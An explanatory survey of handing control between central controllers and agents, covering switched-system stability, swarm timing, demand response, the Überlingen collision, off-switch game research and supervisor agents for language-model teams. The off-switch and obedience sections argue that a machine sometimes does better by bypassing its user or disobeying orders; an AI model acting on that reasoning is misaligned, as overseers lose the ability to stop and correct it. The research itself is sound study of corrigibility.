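Suppose two robots are carrying a beam. Let x₁ be the error in their spacing and x₂ the error in their alignment. The robots' own program would remove both errors if left in charge, and so would the central controller. Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*, gave the standard example of how switching between two such systems can be unstable. Lecture slides from TU Delft use these equations:

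| In charge | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots' program | −x₁ + 10x₂ | −100x₁ − x₂ | x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs |
| Central controller | −x₁ + 100x₂ | −10x₁ − x₂ | x₁ and x₂ have the same sign |

In each row, the terms −x₁ and −x₂ shrink the errors, while the other terms convert one error into the other and back. Under the robots' program, a spacing error of 1 becomes an alignment error of about 3. The signs then become equal, so the controller takes over and turns this into a spacing error of 9. The program would have turned it into a spacing error of 0.9, slightly smaller than the original. After the controller's turn, the signs differ again, the program resumes, and the error triples again. After four handovers, the error is about 82 times its original size, although both systems are stable.

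If the rule is reversed, so that the controller takes over when the signs differ, each swing leaves only 30 per cent of the error. After four swings less than 1 per cent remains, compared with 82 per cent if either system had stayed in control throughout. Switching between the same two controllers can therefore work much better or much worse than using either alone, depending on where the switches happen. *Construction of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Systems using Meshfree Collocation* (2026) includes a more extreme case, in which two systems that are each unstable become stable under a suitable switching rule. In *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026), a pair of systems is unstable if switches can happen anywhere but stable if they happen only in two small regions.

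*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives a test for safe switching between controllers, whether a program or a human operator does the switching. The test uses a *Lyapunov function* for each controller, a number that measures how far the system is from balance and never rises while that controller is in charge. Whenever a controller regains control, its number must be lower than when it last lost control. If this always holds, the deviation stays within bounds, though it may not shrink to zero. The rule for the beam fails the test because the error is always larger when the robots' program regains control than when it lost control.

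Engineers have used such methods on real designs. Some aircraft switch between two conventional controllers, and until the 1990s engineers had tested the stability of these systems only by extensive simulation. In *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, Branicky (1995) proved stability for a realistic set of cases.

### How often control may change hands

A designer who can't choose where handovers happen can limit their frequency instead. In the beam example, a badly timed handover multiplies the error by at most √10, or about 3.2, and between handovers the errors decay as e^(−t). If more than about 1.15 time units always pass between handovers, the errors shrink wherever the handovers occur. This spacing is close to the minimum, since handovers every 1.14 units at the worst possible points would increase the error by about 1 per cent each time.

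A strict minimum interval, or *dwell time*, prevents a controller from stepping in twice in quick succession, which it may need to do in an emergency. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that a limit on the average is enough:

N(s, t) ≤ N₀ + (t − s) / τ_D

Here N(s, t) is the number of handovers of control between time s and time t. The *average dwell time* τ_D is the minimum average time between handovers in the long run, and the *chatter bound* N₀ is the number of extra handovers allowed in a burst. If τ_D is 10 seconds and N₀ is 3, up to nine handovers may occur in any minute, and several of them may come close together.

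Hespanha and Morse proved that if every linear system in a suitable collection is stable by itself, some average dwell time makes the switched system exponentially stable, whatever the chatter bound. This is because, as in the beam example, each handover can multiply the deviation only by a limited factor, and a long enough average interval between handovers gives the deviation time to shrink by more than that. A larger chatter bound allows more temporary growth but doesn't change the final outcome. For the beam, each extra handover in a burst could triple the error.

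The theorem does not cover an override that is unstable by itself. If the controller freezes some robots while the others keep moving, the formation may drift further apart the longer the override lasts, and making handovers rarer would prolong the drift. Limiting handovers helps when the controller and the robots can each restore the group but need time to do it, and does harm when either is making matters worse. Hespanha and Morse note that in nonlinear systems, a required minimum time between switches can let the state go to infinity before the next switch is allowed.

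They therefore also analyse *hysteresis*, which requires a clear advantage before each switch instead of a fixed wait. Their supervisor scores several candidate controllers by recent prediction errors, with lower scores being better. It replaces the current controller only when that controller's score is at least 1 + h times the best one. The resulting average dwell time is

τ_D = ln(1 + h) / (2λm)

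where m is the number of candidates and λ sets how quickly old errors stop counting. With two candidates and λ at 0.01 per second, an h of 0.05 gives an average of only 1.2 seconds between switches, while an h of 0.5 gives about 10 seconds. The gap between the Simplex monitor's two thresholds for the pendulum served the same purpose.

For a group, every handover between the controller and any agent counts as a switch. If a controller overrides each of ten robots once a minute and returns control each time, there are 20 switches a minute, or one every three seconds. This would violate a 10-second average dwell time requirement even though each robot switches only twice a minute. There are also 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of overridden and free robots, and the theorem requires each one that occurs to be stable. Robots that don't affect one another can be treated separately, so the problem is worst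 in tightly coupled groups.

Two results show why trial runs alone are not enough to set the limit. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives an example of a system that is stable when a certain interval is the strict minimum between switches, but not when the same interval is only the average. An engineer who has tested a fleet with at least 10 seconds between overrides therefore can't assume that an average of 10 seconds is safe. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (Morris, 2025) constructs a system with four modes that settles down under every repeating pattern of switches but is not uniformly stable under arbitrary switching. No number of tests on repeating schedules would reveal the problem in such a system.

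### Commands that work better later

The operator of a robot swarm also has to decide when to intervene. Suppose a robot is heading for a point 10 metres away and slows as it approaches, so that its speed in metres per second always equals its remaining distance in metres. The operator now wants it to stop 6 metres from its starting point. If the operator changes the goal at once, the robot slows down early and takes 4.1 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of the new goal. If the operator waits 0.9 seconds, the robot is already that close, because it travelled faster towards the more distant goal. If the operator waits two seconds, the robot overshoots and needs 5.3 seconds in total.

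It can be better to leave a swarm alone for a while after one command before giving the next, an effect researchers call *neglect benevolence*. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defined it formally, proved that it exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for the best time to intervene. The proof shows that waiting is sometimes better, not that delay is a good general policy. The researchers also measured performance by a criterion such as the time needed to reach the second goal, which leaves out any harm the swarm might do in the meantime.

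Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested the idea on 21 people. Each guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area to find 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. Each robot misjudged the heading the operator sent, often by more than 45 degrees, and the robots then reduced their errors by repeatedly averaging their direction with their neighbours'. A new heading introduced new errors and restarted this process. The operator could also order the robots to adjust their spacing.

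In one condition, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and reports took another 10 seconds to return, so the operators had to wait at least 20 seconds to see the effect of a command.

| | No delay | 10 seconds each way |
|---|---|---|
| Commands issued | 27.8 | 17.8 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 |

The connectivity score is zero if the swarm has split up, and higher scores mean the robots are better linked. With the delay, operators gave fewer commands and the swarm held together better, which Walker and colleagues interpret as support for neglect benevolence. But the operators also found fewer targets, so any benefit from leaving the swarm alone did not make up for the harm done by the delay. The experiment did not assign operators different waiting times, which would have tested neglect benevolence more directly.

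It also showed that different purposes need different waiting times. Operators who seldom ordered the robots to adjust their spacing gave them more time to agree on a direction, and 74 per cent of their headings led to agreement. Operators who frequently gave this order had less accurate headings but a better connected swarm. The two groups found similar numbers of targets.

People seem to intervene too soon. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had people change a swarm's shape partway through a manoeuvre, and found that people can learn to approximate the best timing and that displays of how close the robots are to agreement can help. According to Li, Nam and colleagues, in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, people in this research nearly always acted before the best moment.

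Software could choose when to intervene, but Li and colleagues found that people may not want to use it. They gave 11 of 21 participants a program that put swarm behaviours, such as flocking north or gathering together, in the best order to reach a goal, but left participants to decide how long each behaviour should last. On average, these participants used the program for only a quarter of their plans, and the two groups' routes did not differ significantly in length. Frequent users found shorter routes, but they chose how often to use the program and may have been better at the task anyway. The program took up to eight seconds to respond and sometimes led the swarm into a dead end behind an obstacle.

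As a rule of thumb, waiting before intervening helps if the swarm is already moving toward the new goal or is still settling after the last command. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests judging this from the time since the last intervention, how accurately the robots follow their heading and how well they hold together. Waiting does harm if the swarm is moving away from the goal, and it is the wrong choice if a robot is about to hit someone.

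### Rebound after a common block

A heat pump with a thermostat is a very simple agent, which turns itself on when the house is too cool and off when it is warm enough. Suppose a grid operator can block 1,000 heat pumps of 3 kW each. Normally each runs 30 per cent of the time, and because the houses are out of step with one another, the total load stays close to 900 kW. During a block the load falls to zero and all the houses cool. If the block lasts long enough, every thermostat calls for heat when it ends, and the load jumps to 3,000 kW. The override has removed the differences in timing that kept the load steady. (An expected market halt can have a similar effect by giving traders a reason to sell at the same moment.)

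Müller and Jansen (2018), in *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems*, measured this rebound on the Danish island of Bornholm. Their controller could forbid a heat pump to run but could not force it to start. They estimate the average extra load per heat pump after a block as

T × r × (1 − d) × p

where T is the length of the block, r is the share of its usual temperature range that the house loses per hour, d is the share of time the heat pump normally runs, and p is its power. T × r is the probability that the house has become cold enough for the heat pump to restart at once. If it is 1 for all 1,000 houses, the extra load is 0.7 × 3 × 1,000 = 2,100 kW, which brings the total to 3,000 kW. If it is 0.5, the total is 1,950 kW.

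The formula also predicts little rebound in very cold weather, because the heat pumps already run almost constantly and few extra ones can start. It predicts little in warm weather too, because the houses cool too slowly to need heat straight after the block. For 209 houses on Bornholm, the predicted rebound was largest at outdoor temperatures between 11 and 16 °C.

In one experiment, Müller and Jansen blocked the heat pumps in 141 houses from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. and used the remaining houses for comparison. The block reduced the load by 159 kW on average (they had predicted 178 kW), and the rebound then peaked at 128 kW above normal (they had predicted 106 kW). Across all their experiments, the typical error was 6.7 per cent for the reduction but 22.9 per cent for the peak of the rebound, because the peak depends on how close together the heat pumps restart.

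The remedy is to release the agents at different times. Müller and Jansen ran two one-hour blocks on the same 74 houses. The rebound peaked at 65 kW when they released all the heat pumps at once, but stayed below 33 kW when they spread the releases over 45 minutes. They released the fastest-cooling houses first so that no house exceeded its limit. Two trials are not many, but the size of the effect fits the explanation, and simulations show the same pattern. *Demand Response by Aggregates of Domestic Water Heaters* (2023) simulated a controller that lowered the temperature setting of water heaters by up to 2.8 °C. Restoring the setting at once caused a rebound that was about as large as the original reduction and lasted around an hour, while restoring it gradually caused no rebound.

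How long the releases should take depends on the device. In the model used in *Quantification of Residential Flexibility Potential using Global Forecasting Models* (2023), the rebound from electric heaters had almost disappeared after two and a half hours, but that from heat pumps faded much more slowly. Suppose each of the 1,000 heat pumps needs 20 minutes to catch up and the operator releases 100 every 10 minutes. At most 200 are catching up at any time, using 600 kW. By the last release, the other 800 have returned to normal and use about 720 kW, so the load peaks near 1,320 kW instead of 3,000 kW. The last houses wait an extra hour and a half for heat, so the operator may have to release the pumps faster and accept a higher peak.

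A controller that responds to the rebound by blocking all the heat pumps again could prevent the group from ever settling. If it blocks them whenever the load passes 2,000 kW, the jump to 3,000 kW triggers a second block. The houses cool further, and the next release causes the same jump.

A block helps if it moves demand to a time when the grid has room for it and the releases are far enough apart, but it does harm if the rebound creates a higher peak than the one it removed. It may also leave peaks unchanged. *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026) reports a pilot in which direct control of heat pumps and water heaters lowered winter peaks by 2 to 5 kW on average compared with ripple control, an older method that switches many devices with a common signal sent through the power lines. Direct control did not lower peaks compared with leaving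 the devices alone. Part of its advantage over ripple control may therefore have come from undoing a problem that common switching had caused.

### Acting on old reports

A controller correcting an error needs a current measurement of it. Suppose a robot is 1 metre ahead of its place in a formation, and once a second the controller orders it to move back by the full amount in the latest report. If the report is current, the robot is in place after one correction. If the report is one second old, the controller keeps correcting an error that is already gone, and the robot's error in metres cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever. With a two-second delay, the swings grow, and the sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3.

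The swings die out, even with a two-second delay, if the controller orders the robot to move by only a quarter of the reported error. The robot then takes longer to return than it would with current reports and a full correction. A controller with old information can therefore help if it corrects slowly relative to the delay, but quick corrections do harm. If the robot's own sensors are up to date, it may do better without the override.

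Delay and frequent switching can also add to each other's effects, because a late handover leaves the wrong controller in charge for a time. In *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, Vu and Morgansen study linear systems in which both the measurements and the switching signal arrive late. Their result guarantees stability if the delays stay below certain limits and the average dwell time stays above a certain minimum. They apply it to networks of agents that reach agreement by exchanging values while the links between them change.

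Another remedy is to use the old report to predict where the robots are now. In a third condition, Walker and colleagues kept the 10-second delays but showed operators where each robot would be when a new command took effect, based on its heading and speed. Operators found 18.9 targets on average, close to the 19.9 they found without a delay. They still gave only about 19 commands, and the swarm stayed as well connected as it had under delay alone. The display seems to have kept the benefit of less frequent commands while removing most of the harm from old information, although a group of 21 people is too small to rule out a remaining loss in performance. The prediction was easy because the robots moved at a constant speed.

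Delay can be useful for controlling a group of agents. *Engineering sensorial delay to control phototaxis and emergent collective behaviors* (2015) describes robots that responded to the light intensity they had measured some time earlier. By changing only the length of this delay, the experimenters could make the group gather or separate. If a controller overrides such a group through a slow link, an unplanned delay might also reverse what the group does.

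### Stopping one vehicle in a line

Cars are travelling in a line at 20 metres per second with 30 metres between them. A controller detects a hazard and stops the first car, which brakes at 5 m/s² and stops in 40 metres. The second car's driver, human or automatic, takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car travels 20 metres before braking and 40 metres while braking, so it stops 10 metres behind the first. If the driver took two seconds to react, the second car would hit the first just as the first stopped, so an override that was safe for the first car considered alone would have caused a collision.

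A smaller intervention can grow as it passes down a line of cars. Suppose the controller slows the first car by 5 metres per second, and each following car slows by 10 per cent more than the one in front to make up for reacting late. The tenth car behind then slows by 13 metres per second, and the fifteenth has to stop. If each car instead slows by 10 per cent less than the one in front, the tenth slows by only 1.7 metres per second. Control engineers call a line *string stable* when the slowdown shrinks from car to car like this. The controller can then correct one car and leave the others to adapt, whereas in a line where the slowdown grows, even a justified correction can stop traffic far behind.

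Unlike the drivers, a central controller can warn the whole line at once. If all the cars receive the order to brake within a tenth of a second of each other and brake equally hard, each gap shrinks by at most 2 metres instead of 20. A car that misses the message still has to react to the one in front, so the controller can't safely let the cars drive closer together unless the link is reliable.

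## When should the agent's judgement prevail over the controller's?

Suppose a central controller orders every car in a line to brake, but one car's rear sensor detects a lorry that is missing from the controller's data and too close to stop in time. If the car brakes, the lorry may hit it, but if the car doesn't brake, it may hit the one in front.

The case for obeying the controller is that it has information about the whole group, can coordinate the agents, and answers to someone for the result. Each of these is often true, but none guarantees that a particular order is right.

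A controller's information about the whole group can be out of date or lack the one detail that matters. FlightGlobal, reporting safety advice to airline pilots, explains that they should trust their onboard collision-avoidance system over an air traffic controller because the controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

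Coordination takes time and attention, so an overloaded controller may notice a conflict too late. Agents can also sometimes coordinate without a controller. According to the *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), when two airliners come too close, their onboard systems can give complementary advice. One crew is advised to climb and the other to descend.

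Accountability gives a controller's operator a reason to take care, and bad decisions are easier to trace when one party makes every decision. But accountable people still make mistakes, and the controller may not be the only one responsible for the result. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, a British aviation rule, the pilot in command remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

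### When deferring pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine does better by letting a person stop it. A robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person it serves, but it doesn't know how much the action it is considering is worth to them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off is worth 0 to the person.

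If a robot's action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1, acting at once is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average. Deferring to a controller who always judges correctly is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, because the controller would allow the good action and stop the bad one. Unlike the warehouse robot that learned to avoid interruptions, this robot gains from being stoppable, because it treats a stop as evidence that the action was bad.

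If the judge makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.5 × 2(1 − e) − 0.5 × e = 1 − 1.5e

The value of deferring is more than 0.5 as long as e is below one third. If the judge decided by tossing a coin, that value would fall to 0.25, and the robot would do better to act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the general incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

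Here U is the value of the action, E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value. They prove that Δ is never negative if the person is a perfect judge, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

The more confident a robot is that its action is good, the more accurate the judge must be for deferring to be worthwhile. If the robot believes that the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one third, it should defer only if the judge's error rate, e, is below (1 − p)/(1 + p). At p = 0.9, that limit is about 5 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge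 of its driving.

A constant error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out to model a harder case, in which a person cannot rank the options at all, perhaps because they have several aims.

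### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption. In their example, a program has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the program knows whether the code is old or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

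| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the program always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the program instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The program should therefore sometimes bypass the user, even though the user never makes a reasoning error and both want the same thing.

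If the program could tell the user which code it had, the user could allow exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a side that knows everything the other knows can safely make the decision alone. Smaller improvements, such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can surprisingly make it optimal for the machine to defer less often.

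A central controller usually knows about the other agents, while an agent knows about its own surroundings, such as a lorry behind it. If there is time, the best solution is for the agent to send the controller the missing fact.

### Agents that misjudge themselves

An agent that compares acting with deferring has to use its own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose a good action is worth 2, a bad one −1 and a blocked one 0, and the controller misjudges 10 per cent of actions. The agent believes its action is good with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.5. It calculates that acting is worth 1.7 and deferring 1.61, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 0.5 and deferring 0.85. An agent that badly needs correction may therefore be the least willing to accept it.

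Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warranted gave it a stronger incentive to defer to a person but made it less valuable to them. This loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person cares about, then takes the best action according to that estimate, even if the person ordered a different one. Many imperfect orders together can reveal more about the person's aims than the latest order does. The paper proves that, with a correct model of the person, the best robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, though it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

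The result changes if the robot's model is wrong. In the simulations, a robot whose model omitted things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a hospital robot whose model includes speed and battery use but not noise may treat repeated orders to avoid a ward at night as mistakes and drive through. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model was much less harmful, since it made the robot more obedient, and the robot still did better in the long run than a blindly obedient one.

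Milli and colleagues therefore propose a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to take the same action. With their recommended method of estimation, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. This is sensible advice for one robot and one person, but it assumes that obeying is the cautious choice, which may not be true if other agents are following different orders.

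### More than one agent

The off-switch game and the obedience model each have one human and one machine. With many machines, the supervisor's attention becomes scarce. If a person errs 10 per cent of the time when supervising one robot but 40 per cent of the time when supervising ten, the value of deferring in the earlier example falls from 0.85 to 0.4 per robot, below the value of acting alone. *The Oversight Game* addresses this problem of when to use limited oversight, rather than how to work out what the person wants.

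An agent also has to consider whether the other agents will obey the controller. Suppose the controller's plan for the corridor sends robot B back, while the robots' own rule sends robot A back. Either plan would clear the corridor if both robots followed it. But if A follows the controller and B follows the robots' rule, both drive forward and collide.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extended the off-switch game to two robots that can each act or ask a human to choose for them. When each robot had a best action that didn't depend on the other, both were more willing to ask a more reliable human. When they were unsure whether their interests conflicted, in some cases a robot asked less as the human became more reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues calculated these results for a few small games and did not train any robots,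 so it is unclear how common the effect would be.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after their crews followed different sources of advice. A Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. All 71 people died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from recordings.

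Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles, and one controller in Zurich was handling both. Each had an onboard system called TCAS, which first warns the crew of nearby traffic and then, if a collision threatens, issues a *resolution advisory*, such as an instruction to climb or descend.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both onboard systems warn of traffic. |
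| 21:34:49 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's crew begin to descend. Their onboard system advises them to climb, and the Boeing's advises its crew to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it. |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's system advises a faster descent. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on the system's advice, but the controller does not take in the message. |
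| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's system advises a faster climb. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the system was advising a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller could see both aircraft, but he didn't know the most important fact, that the Boeing had received advice to descend, because the onboard systems did not send their advisories to the ground. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. He believed his order had solved the problem, so he turned to a third aircraft.

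According to the BFU, the controller's order would still have averted the collision if the onboard systems had not reacted, so the case does not simply show that the order was wrong and the onboard advice was right. The two systems had also issued compatible advice, which should have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. As in the corridor example, the disaster happened because one crew followed one plan and the other crew followed another. TCAS could reverse its advice when a crew did the opposite, but only under certain conditions, including an altitude difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The BFU found that these conditions were not met.

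The two crews had no common rule for whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's operations manual called air traffic control the most important protection against collisions, and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to it. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The Boeing's operator had based its training on clearer American guidance. The BFU listed the Tupolev crew's decision to continue descending among the immediate causes, but it also blamed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules.

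Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller ordered, unless doing so was too dangerous. In 2004 it called for uniform rules forbidding pilots to manoeuvre against an advisory. It also recommended developing a way to send advisories to controllers automatically.

The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller is not responsible for separating the affected aircraft during this time, but becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the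 aircraft is returning to its clearance.

### Choosing a precedence rule

The simplest rule is that agents always obey the controller. Every agent can then predict what the others will do, provided they all receive the orders. This rule suits slow decisions, such as which robot should take which delivery, and agents whose own judgement is poor. At Überlingen, it would have prevented the collision only if the Boeing's crew had ignored their onboard advice and stayed level. It would also have left both aircraft without a last defence if the controller had never noticed the conflict.

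Another rule lets the agent refuse an order on safety grounds. If the controller orders robot B to reverse and B's sensors detect a third robot behind it, B should refuse. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) applies the same idea to a care-home robot, which should consider the danger if a resident with a mental condition asks for a knife. The robot should also suggest an alternative to a harmful request where it can. Individual residents give the orders there, so the robot has no central plan to disrupt.

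In a group, an unexpected refusal can be as dangerous as a bad order. ICAO's earlier appeal to pilots' best judgement allowed two competent crews to make incompatible choices. Letting an agent refuse is therefore safer if it can refuse only by doing something the others have planned for, such as stopping in a space that the controller keeps clear. Aviation rules also limit which evidence can justify a refusal. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, warns crews not to disregard an advisory on the basis of what they see outside, because they may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

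Under the third rule, whether the agent or the controller prevails depends on how much time is left, which is essentially how aviation now works. *ACAS Bulletin 22* explains that pilots must obey the controller until TCAS issues an advisory, and must then follow the advisory. They must still obey the controller after a traffic warning, although some have wrongly ignored the controller at that point. According to ICAO, advisories usually appear 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The rule also lets pilots refuse an advisory, since warnings about stalling, wind shear or the ground take precedence over TCAS.

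The timings at Überlingen show why the controller should give way late in a conflict. The Boeing received its advisory at 21:34:56, but its descent could not have appeared on the controller's screen until 21:35:12. His first order to the Tupolev had taken nearly eight seconds to speak. Another order of that length would have left about 12 seconds for a crew to react and an aircraft to change direction. The BFU thought it unlikely that he could have given an order in time to avert the collision safely.

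For other agents, a reasonable threshold is whether harm would occur before the controller could receive a report, decide, send an order and have the agent respond. If that takes three seconds and a robot will hit something in one second, the robot should brake without waiting. If robots are only blocking each other, they can wait for the controller. But aviation's rule works well because the onboard systems coordinate their advice and because it is clear when they take precedence over the controller and when they stop. Robots that each swerve according to their own sensors, without coordinating, could still collide.

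People do not always follow even a clear rule. Learmount describes a later incident in which a Boeing 767 pilot obeyed a controller's order to climb instead of an advisory to descend, while an Airbus climbed on its own system's advice. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data covering nine million flight hours to assess pilots' responses to advisories. They classified only 38 per cent of advisories as followed. For 58 per cent, pilots either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still responding incorrectly to almost a third.

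These figures include slow or weak responses and do not show how often a controller had ordered something else. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, did not consider its study well suited to determining the effect on safety directly. According to the full report, Michalski and Drozdowski's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), some aircraft fly in European airspace every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic warnings. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow advisories through the autopilot and flight director, so less depends on a pilot's reaction in the last few seconds.

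## How do supervising agents correct teams of language-model agents?

In many teams of language-model agents, one agent, the *lead* or orchestrator, divides up a task, sends the parts to other agents, reads their results and decides what happens next. The lead often runs on the same model as the workers and differs from them only in its instructions. It can override a worker by sending another message, which the worker decides whether to follow, much as an airline crew does with a controller's radioed order. It can also make a *tool call*, a request that the surrounding software carries out on the model's behalf.

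*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists what a designer has to decide about a lead agent: how it combines the workers' results, whether it can override their decisions, whether the team's memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work ends. A lead agent therefore doesn't automatically have the power to override its workers.

The hierarchy suits what current models do well. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear ranking. Commercial products have adopted the hierarchy too. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a programming assistant in which a lead agent delegates research, debugging and building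 to teammates that work in parallel.

### One task through the loop

Kim and colleagues show how a centrally led team handles questions such as how a merger will affect a company. One agent studies news and regulation, another reads the company's official filings, a third assesses the effect on operations, and the lead agent combines their findings.

Suppose the filings agent reports a debt of $4 million because it overlooked a note that the table is in thousands, while the news agent reports $4 billion. The lead notices the mismatch. It can put the right figure in the final answer without telling the filings agent, which is a substitution. It can also send the agent back to check the units, or give the filings to a different agent and move the first one to another job, which changes the first agent's goal. If the agent keeps returning the same figure, the lead may be able to have the software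 shut it down.

The lead can correct only the errors it detects. If the news agent had not mentioned the debt, the answer would probably have included the $4 million figure.

### SupervisorAgent

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, added a different kind of supervisor, called SupervisorAgent, to existing teams. It monitors the agents' exchanges with one another, with their tools and with stored memory, and steps in when something seems to be going wrong, but it doesn't assign work.

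Asking a language model to review every exchange would cost too much, so an ordinary program acts as a filter and calls the supervisor in only three situations:

- An explicit error has occurred, such as code that fails to run.
- An agent is working inefficiently, for example by paging down through a long document again and again when it could search.
- A tool has returned something very long, such as the raw code of a web page.

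The supervisor then receives the agent's name, the team's overall task, the agent's own task, a record of its recent actions and a summary of its latest step. When diagnosing inefficiency, it also receives a record of all the team's exchanges, which gives it a wider view than any worker has. Its options depend on what triggered the call.

| Action | Effect | Available after |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Lets a repetitive but useful process continue | Inefficiency |
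| Guide | Adds a short hint to what the agent has just observed | Error, inefficiency |
| Correct the observation | Replaces what the agent observed with a cleaned or corrected version | Error, excessive length |
| Run a verification | Has another agent check facts or debug, and returns the result | Error |

These actions change what the agent reads before its next choice but don't block a proposal, so whether they override anything depends on what the agent would otherwise have done. Correcting an observation is still a strong intervention, because the agent never receives the original and can't tell whether the supervisor removed something it needed.

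Lin and colleagues tested the design mainly on GAIA, a set of questions at three levels of difficulty for general-purpose assistants. They added SupervisorAgent to Smolagent, a framework for agent teams, and ran both on GPT-4.1. They measured usage in *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| GAIA questions | Accuracy without / with | Thousands of tokens per task without / with |
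|---|---|---|
| All | 50.9% / 50.9% | 528 / 371 |
| Level 1 | 62.3% / 62.3% | 299 / 258 |
| Level 2 | 53.5% / 51.2% | 620 / 405 |
| Level 3 | 19.2% / 26.9% | 691 / 489 |

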